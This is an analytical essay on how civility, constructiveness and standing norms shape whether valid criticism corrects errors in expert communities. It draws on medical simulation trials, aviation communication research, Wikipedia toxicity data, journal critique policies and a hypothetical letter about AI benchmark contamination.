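# How Civility and Constructiveness Norms Affect Error Correction in Expert Communities

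## How a criticism becomes a correction

Expert communities, such as academic disciplines, specialist forums and advisory panels, are groups whose members judge one another's claims in some field. They sometimes accept mistaken claims and rely on critics to find the mistakes afterward. Their members expect critics to be civil, which means avoiding insults, sneering and guesses about motives, and constructive, which means helping the author, proposing a remedy or adding new work. Either norm can make criticism more useful, but it can also give a community grounds for dismissing a criticism without finding out whether it is correct.

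Helen Longino's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025), traces the view that knowledge depends on criticism back to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper. Mill argued that human judgment is fallible and that only open discussion can correct it. He also thought criticism improved the beliefs that survived it. Popper thought the purpose of criticism was to eliminate false theories, so a refutation that offers no remedy fully achieves his aim but only part of Mill's.

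### Five steps

An objection is a stated reason for thinking that a published or accepted claim is wrong. A valid objection identifies a real error, whatever its tone and whoever makes it. Objections that identify no real error and cost time to read are noise. Even a valid objection has to pass five steps before it does any good:

1. Someone notices the error.
2. That person decides to speak.
3. The objection gets past a screen, which is any rule or person that decides which objections get a full reading. Journal editors and forum moderators are screens, and so is a word limit on letters.
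4. People who can change the claim respond to the objection on its merits. This response is uptake.
5. The record changes, so that later readers find the corrected claim.

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data, provides examples of failure at several of these steps. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) gathered them in *Position* to argue that the field's conferences should open a track for refutations. In their experience, finding a deep flaw in a paper and proving that it matters takes much longer than the few weeks conference reviewers have. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one, but said so only on Twitter and never wrote it up, believing that the community would not value such a paper. In another case, Schaeffer posted a public comment accusing a conference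 submission's authors of suppressing contrary evidence. The official handling the submission rejected it, but the conference overruled that decision and gave the paper a distinction. The record can also stay wrong after an author has conceded the point. Researchers have cited the paper behind Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into numbers, nearly 14,000 times, although its second author has said publicly that the other author's results could not be reproduced. A reader has to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

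These are anecdotes, and the story of the overruled rejection comes from the critic who lost. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that each of their stories probably has another side, and that peer-reviewed evidence on post-publication critiques (letters, comments or papers that criticize published work) is scarce. The cases show that objections can fail at these points, but not how often they do.

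The last step is difficult because published papers are hard to amend. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) compares them with software, whose bugs programmers expect and patch. The usual choices for a paper are retraction, which removes it altogether, or an erratum, a short notice that later readers may miss. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the large machine learning conferences generally have no process for attaching errata and no power to make authors withdraw papers. Authors who must choose between disgrace and silence have a reason to resist an objection, however kindly the critic words it.

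### Manner, content and standing

Three kinds of norm affect these steps, and people often run them together when they call a critic "unprofessional".

Civility norms are norms of manner. The political theorist Teresa Bejan describes civility as the minimum of respectful behavior that keeps a conversation going. *The Cost of Rotten Speech*, Alexandra Frye's essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, uses this definition and argues that hostility drives people out of discussions, beginning with those who dislike conflict and those from marginalized groups. Frye writes about social media and presents no data on experts, but if the argument holds among them, a civility norm helps at the second step, because more of the people who notice errors will say so. The same norm can do harm at the third step if a moderator deletes a correct objection for its tone. This is a false rejection,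 in which a screen turns away a valid objection. The norm can also do harm at the fourth step if the author responds to the tone and leaves the error alone.

Constructiveness norms govern the content of criticism, and their main drawback is probably that they discourage critics from speaking. Finding an error and repairing it take different skills and very different amounts of time. A mathematician may see at once that a proof fails but have no idea how to mend it, and may keep quiet if the community expects a mended proof. An editor who wants new results in every submission will also reject a bare refutation at initial screening. At the fourth and fifth steps, though, a proposed remedy can help a good deal because the people in charge have less to work out before they act.

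Norms of standing concern who may speak. An outsider is a critic without the training, post or standing that the community normally expects. A forum that accepts posts only from established members, or a panel that hears only invited witnesses, screens by standing. This saves time but also blocks outsiders with valid objections. Standing can also lead a community to tolerate bad manners. In *Conversation with Helen Longino* (De Toffoli 2025), Longino recalls presenting early ideas on objectivity at a philosophy meeting where the commentator was "so hostile", and worse in person than in the written remarks sent beforehand. The commentator had a formal place on the program, and an uninvited member of the audience might not have been allowed to behave that way.

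### Merton's skepticism and Longino's conditions

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why a research community should welcome objections in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He inferred four norms of science from what scientists did, wrote and grew indignant about. One is organized skepticism: scientists suspend judgment and examine every belief by empirical and logical criteria, both as an institution and as a matter of personal method. Merton attributed the near absence of fraud in science to scrutiny by fellow experts, not to unusual honesty among scientists.

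That confidence now looks misplaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between a vaccine and autism, which took 12 years to debunk. In discussing organized skepticism, Merton also wrote mostly about resistance from churches, states and economic interests, and little about scientists who resent skepticism from one another.

Another of Merton's norms, universalism, bears on standing because it holds that a claim's acceptance must not depend on who makes it. The author's race, nationality, religion, class and "personal qualities" are irrelevant. Merton recalls that Charles II rebuked the Royal Society for trying to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who did pioneering work with population figures, and told it to admit any more such tradesmen it found. Taken literally, universalism protects rude critics as well as unqualified ones, because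 rudeness is a personal quality.

Longino asked what a community must do for its criticism to improve its knowledge. Her argument starts from a gap between data and theory. Data alone do not single out one theory; researchers connect the two through background assumptions, and for some of those assumptions nobody has evidence. People who share an assumption rarely notice it, so the check has to come from people with other points of view. Longino sets four conditions:

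- **Venues.** The community provides places where critics and authors can meet, such as journals and conferences.
- **Uptake.** Beliefs in the community shift over time in response to the criticism.
- **Shared standards.** Everyone can find out by what standards the community judges arguments, so that critics can appeal to them.
- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Any perspective counts at the outset as able to contribute. A person can lose equal standing by failing to engage with criticism or respond to it.

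Longino told De Toffoli that her key idea was criticism that people take up and answer, rather than merely express. Her uptake condition is about what people believe, however, which can differ from the published record. Specialists may all know that a famous result failed while newcomers go on citing it.

The condition of shared standards also screens out some criticism. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, points out that, for Longino, a community owes a response only to criticism that bears on its own goals. Yet Longino also wants those goals to be open to criticism. Lari's example is the feminist economists who object that mainstream economics pursues too narrow a kind of knowledge. Economists may ignore them under the first principle but must answer them under the second. Lari proposes separating two discussions. Within ordinary research, a criticism must serve the community's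 goals to require a reply. In a debate about the research itself, critics may attack the goals if they appeal to some wider purpose of science. In practice, a community could assign every uncomfortable objection to the second discussion and then never hold that discussion.

Tempered equality is, according to the encyclopedia, "perhaps the most controversial" of Longino's four conditions, and it conflicts with any kind of screening. Under this condition, critics start with equal standing and lose it through their conduct in the exchange. Screening happens before any exchange. Rejecting an objection for its tone, its lack of a remedy or its author's missing credentials takes away the critic's standing on grounds that Longino does not list, before anyone learns whether the critic would have answered a reply. But no community has time to read everything, and some critics keep repeating the same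 objection, a problem that other philosophers have raised against Longino. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), on communities of AI agents that do research, requires institutions both to respond meaningfully to challenges and to separate substantive criticism from "unproductive contestation". The second seems hard to do without some screening.

### One error in three letters

Suppose a company reports that its new AI model gives the safe answer to 96% of the 1,000 questions in a safety benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. A reader suspects that the questions were in the model's training data, the text it learned from, in which case the score may reflect memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens this problem to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam.

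The reader can check this without seeing the company's files if the company has published a base model, the version before any fine-tuning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes the method. The tester gives the model a few solved questions and one unsolved one, and lets it keep writing after it has answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with further questions and answers from the same test, in order and with a spelling mistake intact, though none of them was in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, this way. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place to last among four models.

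Say that the same method makes the invented company's model reproduce 300 of the 1,000 safety questions, and that marking those 300 wrong lowers its score from 96% to 67%. The reader now has a valid objection. The model may still be safe, since it might have answered many of the 300 correctly without having seen them, but the published figure is no longer good evidence of it. The reader could write to the company in any of these ways:

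- "Thank you for releasing this model. I may be missing something, but it seems to know about 300 of the test questions by heart (script attached). Fresh questions would settle the matter, and I have drafted 50."
- "The 96% figure is wrong. The model reproduces 300 of the 1,000 test questions from memory. The attached script shows this."
- "Amazing what a model can do with the answer key. Either nobody at this company knows how to run a test or nobody wanted to. Script attached, for anyone there who can use one."

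The polite note satisfies both norms. The blunt refutation offers no remedy but insults nobody, so it breaks only the constructiveness norm. The sneer breaks both, so comparing it with the polite note can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of offering a remedy. To isolate tone, a researcher would compare the sneer with the blunt refutation, since neither offers a remedy.

All three letters report the same error, which the reader noticed in the same way. They first differ at the second step, because the polite note took days of extra work on new questions, and a busier reader would never have sent it. At the third step, a strict moderator deletes the sneering letter, and an editor who wants new work rejects the refutation. A venue that accepts only established researchers turns away all three, however polite they are.

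We can only guess how the company would weigh each letter, but their weak points are easy to see. The sneer includes an accusation that the script does not support. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, from which developers collect training text in bulk. The company may therefore have trained on the questions without anyone there knowing. If so, it can truthfully deny the accusation and never mention the 300 questions. The polite note's "I may be missing something" invites the reply that the company's own checks found no leak. That reply settles little, because *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that no single method detects every kind of contamination, so a clean result shows only what one method could find with the access it had. The blunt letter gives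 the company the fewest ways to avoid the criticism.

The company might publish a corrected score, abandon the benchmark or do nothing. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in February 2026, about 18 months after publishing it. Its audit had shown that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Unlike the hypothetical reader, OpenAI had built that version of the benchmark, run the audit and controlled its own reporting, so its objection didn't have to get past anyone else.

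Suppose that the venue enforces both norms and that the reader's first draft was the sneer. The reader might cut the jokes, draft some questions and send the polite note. The norms would then have changed only the phrasing, with some extra work for the reader, and the company would still learn of the error. Or the reader might send the sneer anyway and have the moderator block it, or give up and send nothing. In either case, the norms would have kept out a valid objection. So do the norms change which valid objections get through, or only how critics phrase them? This is hard to measure because unsent objections aren't recorded. Even if rude objections fail more often, rudeness may not be the cause, since rude critics may also be wrong more often. Answering the question requires comparisons in which the error stays the same while the wording or the author changes, and some estimate of how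 many critics rewrite their objections and how many give up.

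## How rudeness and politeness affect who reports errors

Tone can affect how many of the people who notice an error speak up, and whether anyone acts on what they say. Researchers have studied both effects mostly in hospitals, aircraft cockpits and online communities, and seldom among scholars reading one another's papers. Most of the evidence that rudeness does harm comes from studies of whether people speak up, while most of the evidence that politeness does harm comes from studies of whether others act on their reports.

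It also matters who is rude. In the example of the three letters, it was the critic. In most of the hospital experiments, a senior person or a visitor is rude, and the researchers watch how the staff or students behave afterward. A civility norm restrains both the critic who sneers and the professor who humiliates questioners.

### Silence in front of a discouraging senior

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) reports a trial in which 55 medical students each assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation. The students had just learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. The surgeon encouraged 28 of them, chosen at random, with scripted lines such as "Your opinion is important," and discouraged the other 27 with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The surgeon then told every student to cut without burning,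 which was a mistake. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

That is a very large effect, and the outcome is a valid objection to a real error, made in time to prevent it. Few other studies of tone measure anything so close to error correction. But the discouraging script also told students to keep their questions for another day, so some of them may have been obeying an instruction rather than reacting to the surgeon's tone. The trial also had no neutral surgeon for comparison, so it can't separate the harm of discouragement from the benefit of encouragement.

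A similar trial with doctors had a different result. In *Power and conflict* (2015), 34 trainees faced a simulated airway emergency in which a consultant anesthetist, played by a confederate, made clearly incorrect decisions. The consultant was either strict and hierarchical or open and inclusive. According to PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, how likely trainees were to speak up did not differ significantly between the two. With only 34 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the two results together suggest that explicitly telling people to save their questions may silence them more than a forbidding manner does, or that doctors are harder to silence than students.

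Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, tested whether a milder form of rudeness, a passing insult, affects how well a team works. They recruited 72 staff from the neonatal intensive care units of four Israeli hospitals and formed 24 teams of one physician and two nurses. Each team treated a mannequin representing a premature baby whose condition was rapidly getting worse. The teams believed that a visiting American expert was watching by webcam. In 13 teams, the expert remarked beforehand that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Halfway through, he added that staff like those he had observed there "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other 11 teams heard neutral remarks. The expert never commented on the performance of the team he was watching.

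Three judges who did not know which teams had heard the insults then scored each person from 1 (failed) to 5 (excellent). The insulted staff averaged 2.65 for diagnosis against 3.18 for the others, and 2.77 against 3.26 for procedures. One of the widest gaps, 2.15 against 3.18, was in recognizing cardiac tamponade, a buildup of fluid that presses on the heart. The judges also rated whether each person shared vital information promptly and seemed comfortable asking teammates for help. Insulted teams did worse on both. This finding bears most on error reporting, because a team loses the chance to correct a problem when a nurse notices it but doesn't tell the others.

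The paper's discussion section overstates the effect of rudeness, crediting it with 52% of the variation in diagnostic performance and 43% in procedural performance. Those figures come from a statistical model that also included information-sharing and help-seeking. Rudeness alone accounted for 10.0% and 11.2%. The same judges scored information-sharing and performance from the same videos, so a good general impression of someone could have raised both scores and exaggerated the link between them. The researchers also assigned whole teams to hear insults but compared average scores as if the 72 people were independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

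GeriPal, a medical blog, raises a more basic doubt about whether the rudeness or something else in the expert's remarks hurt the teams' performance. For instance, the expert also told the teams that an authority expected little of them, which might have hurt their performance even if said politely. The Bottom Line's *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, an appraisal of the trial for clinicians, adds that nobody knows how much half a point on this scale would matter to a patient.

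A later trial with nurses had mixed results. *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, a review, describes how Johnson and colleagues (2020) put 58 nurses into teams of two to four for a resuscitation exercise. An actor was uncivil to some teams beforehand. Overall scores for resuscitation, teamwork and thinking did not differ significantly, but 66% of the teams exposed to incivility made the major error of giving two shocks, compared with none of the others. The difference in errors could be a real effect on one kind of mistake or partly luck, because the trial had few teams and measured several outcomes.

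### Who keeps contributing

People who leave a community can't report errors there, and those who become less active have fewer chances to. Two large studies are relevant, but both give weaker evidence of cause and effect than the hospital trials.

Silbiger and Stubler (2019), in *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, surveyed 1,106 people in 46 countries who had submitted papers in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They defined an unprofessional peer review comment as one that lacked constructive criticism, attacked the author instead of the work, relied on personal opinion instead of evidence, or was cruel. Fifty-eight percent of respondents had received at least one, and 70% of those had received several.

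White men, men of color, white women and women of color were about equally likely to have received such comments, but they reported different degrees of harm. (The researchers counted the few nonbinary respondents with the women.) White men had an estimated 40% chance of saying the experience had not made them doubt their scientific ability at all, compared with 30% for men of color, 23% for women of color and 20% for white women. Women of color were the most likely to report that the comments had greatly delayed their careers, with an estimated chance of 20%.

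These figures do not measure how common unprofessional reviews are among scientists in general. The researchers recruited through social media, mailing lists and emails to colleagues and to organizations concerned with diversity, and people with a bad experience had more reason to answer. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review*, a later study of the same problem, describes the sample as self-selecting. Respondents also estimated the harm to themselves, sometimes years afterward.

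Under this definition, a courteous review that found a fatal error but proposed nothing might count as lacking constructive criticism, just as a cruel one would. The survey therefore cannot show how much of the harm came from insults and how much from refutation without suggestions. Silbiger and Stubler also did not ask whether respondents later reviewed fewer papers or kept quiet about errors, so the connection to error correction is an inference. If harsh reviews discourage some groups more than others, a field may lose the people best placed to notice assumptions that everyone else shares, and Longino's argument depends on those critics.

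Wikipedia offers a record of what people did, where the survey has only what they remembered. On Wikipedia, reporting an error and correcting it are often the same act, since most readers can edit most pages. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, examined all 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. They used an automatic classifier to find toxic comments, setting the threshold at a score that about eight in ten human readers would agree with. They then counted the days on which each editor made at least one change, in the 100 days before a toxic comment and the 100 days after it. For comparison, they took similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment. Their estimate of the loss is

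Δ = (days after toxic − days before toxic) − (days after ordinary − days before ordinary).

In the English edition, Δ was −1.2 days, averaged over about 36,000 editors. In the other five editions it ranged from −0.3 (Italian) to −1.9 (French). The average loss was only about one day in a hundred, but editors varied a good deal, with some carrying on as before and others leaving for good. Newcomers were especially vulnerable, and those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who did not.

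Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that toxic comments may be part of a wider quarrel, which could explain some of the editors' lost activity. Their measure also counts all editing days equally. Some of the people who received abuse were probably making bad edits, and losing them would have done Wikipedia little harm. However, in a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors that Smirnov and colleagues cite, 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they had stopped altogether. Reports of psychologists leaving their field over harsh critics, and of people afraid to comment on the AI forum LessWrong, also suggest that hostility discourages participation, though they too rely on people's own accounts.

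### Hints in the cockpit

Politeness can also hinder error correction, and the best evidence comes from aviation. On an airliner, the captain has final authority and the first officer is second in command, but each is supposed to watch for the other's mistakes. Investigators have long noticed that junior crew members sometimes see a danger, mention it gently and fail to get the captain's attention.

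In 1978, a United Airlines crew was circling near Portland, Oregon, with a landing gear problem. The captain asked the flight engineer to calculate the landing weight, assuming another fifteen minutes in the air. "Not enough," the engineer replied. "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." Somebody said "Right." The engineer had stated the problem accurately but left the captain to decide what to do. The plane later ran out of fuel and crashed.

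In the NASA report *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) analyzed that transcript and seven others from accidents. They divided the crews' talk into 1,725 utterances and graded each for mitigation, meaning how much the speaker softened it. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly mitigated. To check their grades, they had airline crew members grade a sample, and the two sets agreed about 80% of the time.

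Junior crew members softened their requests more than their superiors did. Crew members were less likely to take up a new subject if the speaker had softened it (266 utterances, p = 0.006), and the captain was less likely to approve a proposed action if the proposal was softened (62 utterances, p = 0.008). The finding about proposals is less certain because it was clear in the six transcripts that the researchers had set aside for testing but not in the two they had used to develop their hypotheses.

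Crews spoke more directly once they recognized an emergency. But Goguen and colleagues date an emergency from when the whole crew, including the captain, attends to it. A first officer who alone has seen the danger therefore has to get through to the captain before then, while the crew is still speaking politely.

All eight flights ended in accidents, so the sample leaves out flights on which a hint was enough to prevent one. The NASA report also didn't compare different wordings of the same warning. People tend to soften suggestions they are unsure of, so captains may have ignored some softened suggestions because the suggestions were weak, not because of how they were worded. The report gives significance tests but no failure rates, so it doesn't show how much more often softened suggestions failed.

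In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) described eight incidents to 157 male pilots from three American airlines and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. Captains read about mistakes by a first officer, and first officers read about the same mistakes by a captain. When the pilot at the controls was flying toward a storm, captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right," while first officers mostly hinted, with remarks such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean," referring to an echo on the weather radar.

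Both ranks were more direct when the danger was greater, but not equally. Captains phrased 47% of their requests as commands in low-risk incidents and 63% in high-risk ones. First officers' use of what Fischer and Orasanu call crew obligation statements, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", rose from 4% to 16%, but they still hinted most often. The researchers repeated the exercise with 376 European pilots and found the same general pattern, with smaller differences between the ranks. In a comparison of 31 American women pilots with matched men, rank predicted directness but gender did not. Hinting therefore seems to result more from subordinate status than from temperament or upbringing, although pilots may speak differently in the air than they write at a desk.

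First officers still sometimes failed to challenge captains after the early studies. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board called for assertiveness training for first officers after a 2009 crash. The first officer had not pressed the captain about continuing the approach, even as both struggled with the effects of uneven wing flaps. The board also wanted captains to learn to lead in a way that supports assertive first officers.

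Fischer and Orasanu's work also suggests that courtesy itself may not make a correction less effective. They asked 63 American pilots to rate how well differently worded corrections of the same errors would get them to do what the speaker wanted. Captains rated obligation statements, stated preferences and hints from first officers above commands. First officers also rated captains' obligation statements above commands, even when the risk was high. Adding a reason raised a correction's rating without making it seem less direct.

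The captains who liked hints were rating messages they had already read and understood, and the researchers had defined an effective message partly as one that keeps a good atmosphere in the crew. Their preference therefore does not contradict the accident transcripts, in which softened warnings failed. In a busy cockpit, a captain may not recognize a hint as a warning at all. "I think we need to deviate right about now" is courteous and still makes clear what has to happen. Written criticism can also be both polite and clear. "I may be missing something, but the model reproduces 300 of the test questions" states the error, while "it might be interesting to look at the training data" leaves the author to guess that there is one.

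### Groups told to criticize and groups told to mind their words

Cockpit crews soften their words without being told to, but some experiments have imposed a norm on a group and measured the result. Brainstorming groups are usually told never to criticize, on the theory that people who fear judgment keep their ideas to themselves. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this rule on groups in the United States and France in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004). They told some groups not to criticize, told others to debate and criticize one another's ideas, and gave a third set no such advice. In general, the groups told to debate came up with more ideas than those told not to criticize.

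This is evidence against the assumption that permission to criticize silences people. But the researchers counted ideas, and none of the groups had an error to find. The participants also knew that everyone had received the same instruction, so they had little reason to take criticism as hostile. When someone objects without being asked, others don't have that reassurance, and they may respond differently than they would to assigned dissent.

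Jack Goncalo and colleagues (2015), in *Creativity from Constraint?*, studied a norm about manner, the expectation that group members be "politically correct". The norm raised creativity in mixed-sex groups and lowered it in same-sex groups. The researchers attribute the gain to reduced uncertainty. Men and women working together may worry about giving offense, and a clear rule about how to behave frees them to say what they think. People already at ease with one another have less to gain from such a rule and may feel constrained by it.

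If the same holds for criticism, whether civility norms help or hurt depends on the community. A code of conduct may make a seminar of old colleagues less frank but bring more contributors to a forum of strangers from different fields. This extrapolates from experiments on creativity, which used small, temporary groups with no careers at stake.

In some research fields, an unwritten norm against public criticism may already have the same effect as the brainstorming rule. In *Only positive reinforcement for researchers in some fields*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica describes planning a talk with a senior colleague in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Mentioning a flaw in some well-known recent work would have helped the argument, but the colleague said, "We can't do that anymore." Jessica also recalls a visiting speaker who had a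 blunt exchange with a professor in the audience. The exchange seemed normal to the speaker, who later gathered that some students had found it embarrassing and inappropriate.

Jessica describes two ways of coping with the norm. One is to surround a criticism with detail and praise, and the other is to write a general paper about a common mistake so that no particular author feels attacked. The general paper may well improve later work, but someone who reads one of the flawed papers has no way of knowing that the criticism applies to it. This is one person's account, and some economists who commented on the post found such a culture hard to imagine.

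### The same objection in two tones

None of these studies showed experts the same valid objection in civil and uncivil versions and asked whether it was right. Fischer and Orasanu's rating task came closest because it varied the wording while keeping each error the same, but none of the wordings was insulting, and pilots rated how effective they were, not whether they were true. The hospital trials varied the behavior of a bystander or of the person who might receive an objection. The Wikipedia study compared different comments sent to different people.

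Most of the studies also measure test scores, days of activity, ideas, or people's own estimates of harm, rather than whether errors were corrected. Only the surgical trial and the accident transcripts show whether a warning about a real hazard changed what people did, but their results differ. Students spoke up more when the surgeon welcomed it, while crews' politely softened warnings often went unheeded.

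These results need not conflict, because they concern different steps. Suppose that N people notice a real error, that a share s of them speak up, and that a share h of those who speak get a response on the merits. The number of valid objections that get through is

N × s × h.

A civility norm may raise s by making it less frightening to object, and may lower h by making objections vaguer or by giving moderators a reason to delete rude ones. The norm helps overall if s rises by a larger factor than h falls. In the surgical trial, s rose from 30% to 82%. If a norm had that effect in another community, h could fall by almost two-thirds without reducing the number of valid objections that get through. If s rose only from 30% to 36%, a fall of one-sixth in h would cancel the gain.

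Nobody has measured both shares in one expert community. The surgical figure is probably near the upper end of the effect a change of tone can have, since it compares an explicit invitation with an explicit rebuff, and the trial of anesthetists found no significant change. The people who gain from civility may also differ from those who lose. Beginners and newcomers seem to gain the most from a civil reception, while the people who lose are those whose correct objections are worded too softly to be noticed or too rudely for a moderator to allow.

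## Why criticism without a remedy is discounted

Editors and colleagues can discount an objection that insults nobody, like the blunt refutation among the three letters, because the critic offers nothing else. When they ask for "constructive" criticism, they may want the critic to propose a fix or a rival theory, to read the author charitably, or to add enough new work for the criticism to count as a contribution. These demands take very different amounts of work, and a critic can meet one and fail the others.

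### What each demand costs

The demand for a fix is usually the heaviest burden on critics. The researcher who found that the inventors of a training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one could show this by rerunning the standard algorithm with better settings. Inventing an algorithm that does beat the standard one is a research project that may fail. The gap between finding an error and fixing it is wider for outsiders. A statistician may see that the analysis of a clinical trial doesn't support its conclusion, but can't enroll new patients and run the trial again, as a rival hospital might. The demand for a fix therefore favors critics with laboratories and budgets, even if nobody asks about credentials.

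Reading charitably means looking for an interpretation on which the author's claim holds up before declaring it wrong. This usually takes little effort, and it saves everyone time when an objection rests on a misreading. It takes much more effort when the claim is vague. In a remark quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that a paper on InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private, called the method private "without ever saying what that means". Without a definition, nobody can show that the method fails. A charitable critic would have to supply one before attacking the method, and the inventors could then reply that they had meant something else. Supplying a definition is even harder for outsiders, who don't know what people in the field usually mean by their looser terms.

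The demand for new work is often a written rule. Brewin (2023), in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, gives examples from leading psychology journals. The *Journal of Psychopathology and Clinical Science* required critical commentaries to contain original data. *Psychological Science* required new data or a reanalysis of existing data, although it also accepted brief letters, limited to one published letter per person. The *Journal of Applied Psychology* expected commentaries to make a substantive scientific contribution. It left factual errors to the original authors, who would publish a one-page correction, so the decision fell to the people with the most reason to deny the error.

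### When a claim needs a replacement

There is a serious argument for demanding a rival theory. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists give up a paradigm, the body of theory and model results that guides work in a field, only when they have another to replace it. Every theory conflicts with some observations, so if one conflict were enough reason to drop a theory, scientists would have to drop them all. In Kuhn's view, a scientist who rejects a paradigm without adopting another has stopped doing science.

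The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this into a rule in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. For Lakatos, a theory T is falsified only when someone proposes a theory T′ that meets three conditions:

- T′ predicts new facts, which T made improbable or ruled out.
- T′ explains everything that T explained successfully.
- Observations have confirmed some of the new predictions.

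Under this rule, no experiment can falsify a theory by itself. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in an assumption used along with the theory. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and they again proposed an unknown planet, but it did not exist. This time Newton's theory was at fault. Astronomers still had good reason to keep it until Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915, because it predicted nearly everything else and no other theory did better.

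This is a good argument about broad theories, because people use them as tools and a flawed tool may be better than none. It doesn't apply to single findings. If a researcher mislabeled the samples in an experiment, the published result has no support, even if nobody knows the correct one. Likewise, a gap in a proof is a gap even if no one can close it. Researchers can always give up a false finding and admit that nobody knows the answer.

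Many machine learning papers also claim that a new method beats an old one, so critics already have an alternative to point to. A paper that won an award in 2022 at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, claimed that condensing a dataset before training protects the privacy of the people in it. Carlini and two coauthors did not have to invent a better method to challenge this. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, they answered that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative and that a widely used standard technique outperformed it. They also showed that one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than its conclusion, so the theorem proved nothing beyond what it assumed.

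For a forecast, which falls between a theory and a finding, a worked alternative tells readers much more than an objection alone. Several prominent papers predicted that AI models would quickly deteriorate as developers trained them on text and images made by earlier models. Critics pointed out that the experiments behind this prediction trained each new model only on the previous model's output, as if developers would discard all their older data. Only calling that assumption unrealistic would have been fair but weak, since nobody could say how much it mattered. The critics also trained models on a mixture of real and generated data and found little or no deterioration.

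The demand that critics offer a remedy is weakest for safety claims, even those as broad as a theory. People use these claims to justify actions such as releasing a model, and whoever wants to act should have the evidence. In the earlier example of the leaked test questions, the reader's inability to write a better test doesn't make the company's 96% figure any more reliable. The company can still reasonably ask what it should use instead, because a leaky test may catch a model that fails badly, and scrapping the test could leave no check at all. But it can withdraw the figure before anyone answers that question.

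### Little room for critics in journals

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, reviewed journals' policies, as of late 2019 and early 2020, on criticism of papers they had published. The sample was the 15 journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal) in each of 22 disciplines, 330 in all. Of these, 207 (63%) accepted post-publication critiques in some form, including all 15 in clinical medicine but only 2 of the 15 in mathematics. Of the 123 that did not, 83 belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, under whose guidelines journals should allow debate after publication, on their own site or an outside one.

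The 207 journals that accepted critiques often limited them tightly. They offered 250 ways of submitting a critique, of which 162 had a numerical word limit but only 49 a numerical deadline. Where journals stated a number, the median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks from the publication of the original article. Letters, the most common option, had stricter median limits of 500 words and 8 weeks. At the extreme, the *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of up to 175 words within three weeks, and the *Lancet* allowed up to 250 words within two weeks.

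The statistician Douglas Altman had already objected to the 175-word and two-week limits in 2005, in *Unjustified Restrictions on Letters to the Editor*. He argued that nobody can explain a subtle problem of method in 175 words, and that a deadline implies that speed matters more than content. His earlier protest about deadlines at six leading medical journals had led three of them to make their rules stricter. He had left word limits out of that protest because its own word limit left no space for the complaint. Such limits also make the demand for a remedy nearly impossible to meet, since a critic can barely describe an error in 175 words.

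Hardwicke and colleagues then sampled 2,066 research articles published in 2018 in the journals that accepted critiques, and checked whether each article's web page linked to a critique. Only 39 did (1.9%). Nineteen of those were in clinical medicine, and 15 of the 22 disciplines had none. Because some journals may not link to the critiques they publish, the researchers also checked what share of the items in a similar sample were themselves critiques, and found 5.6%.

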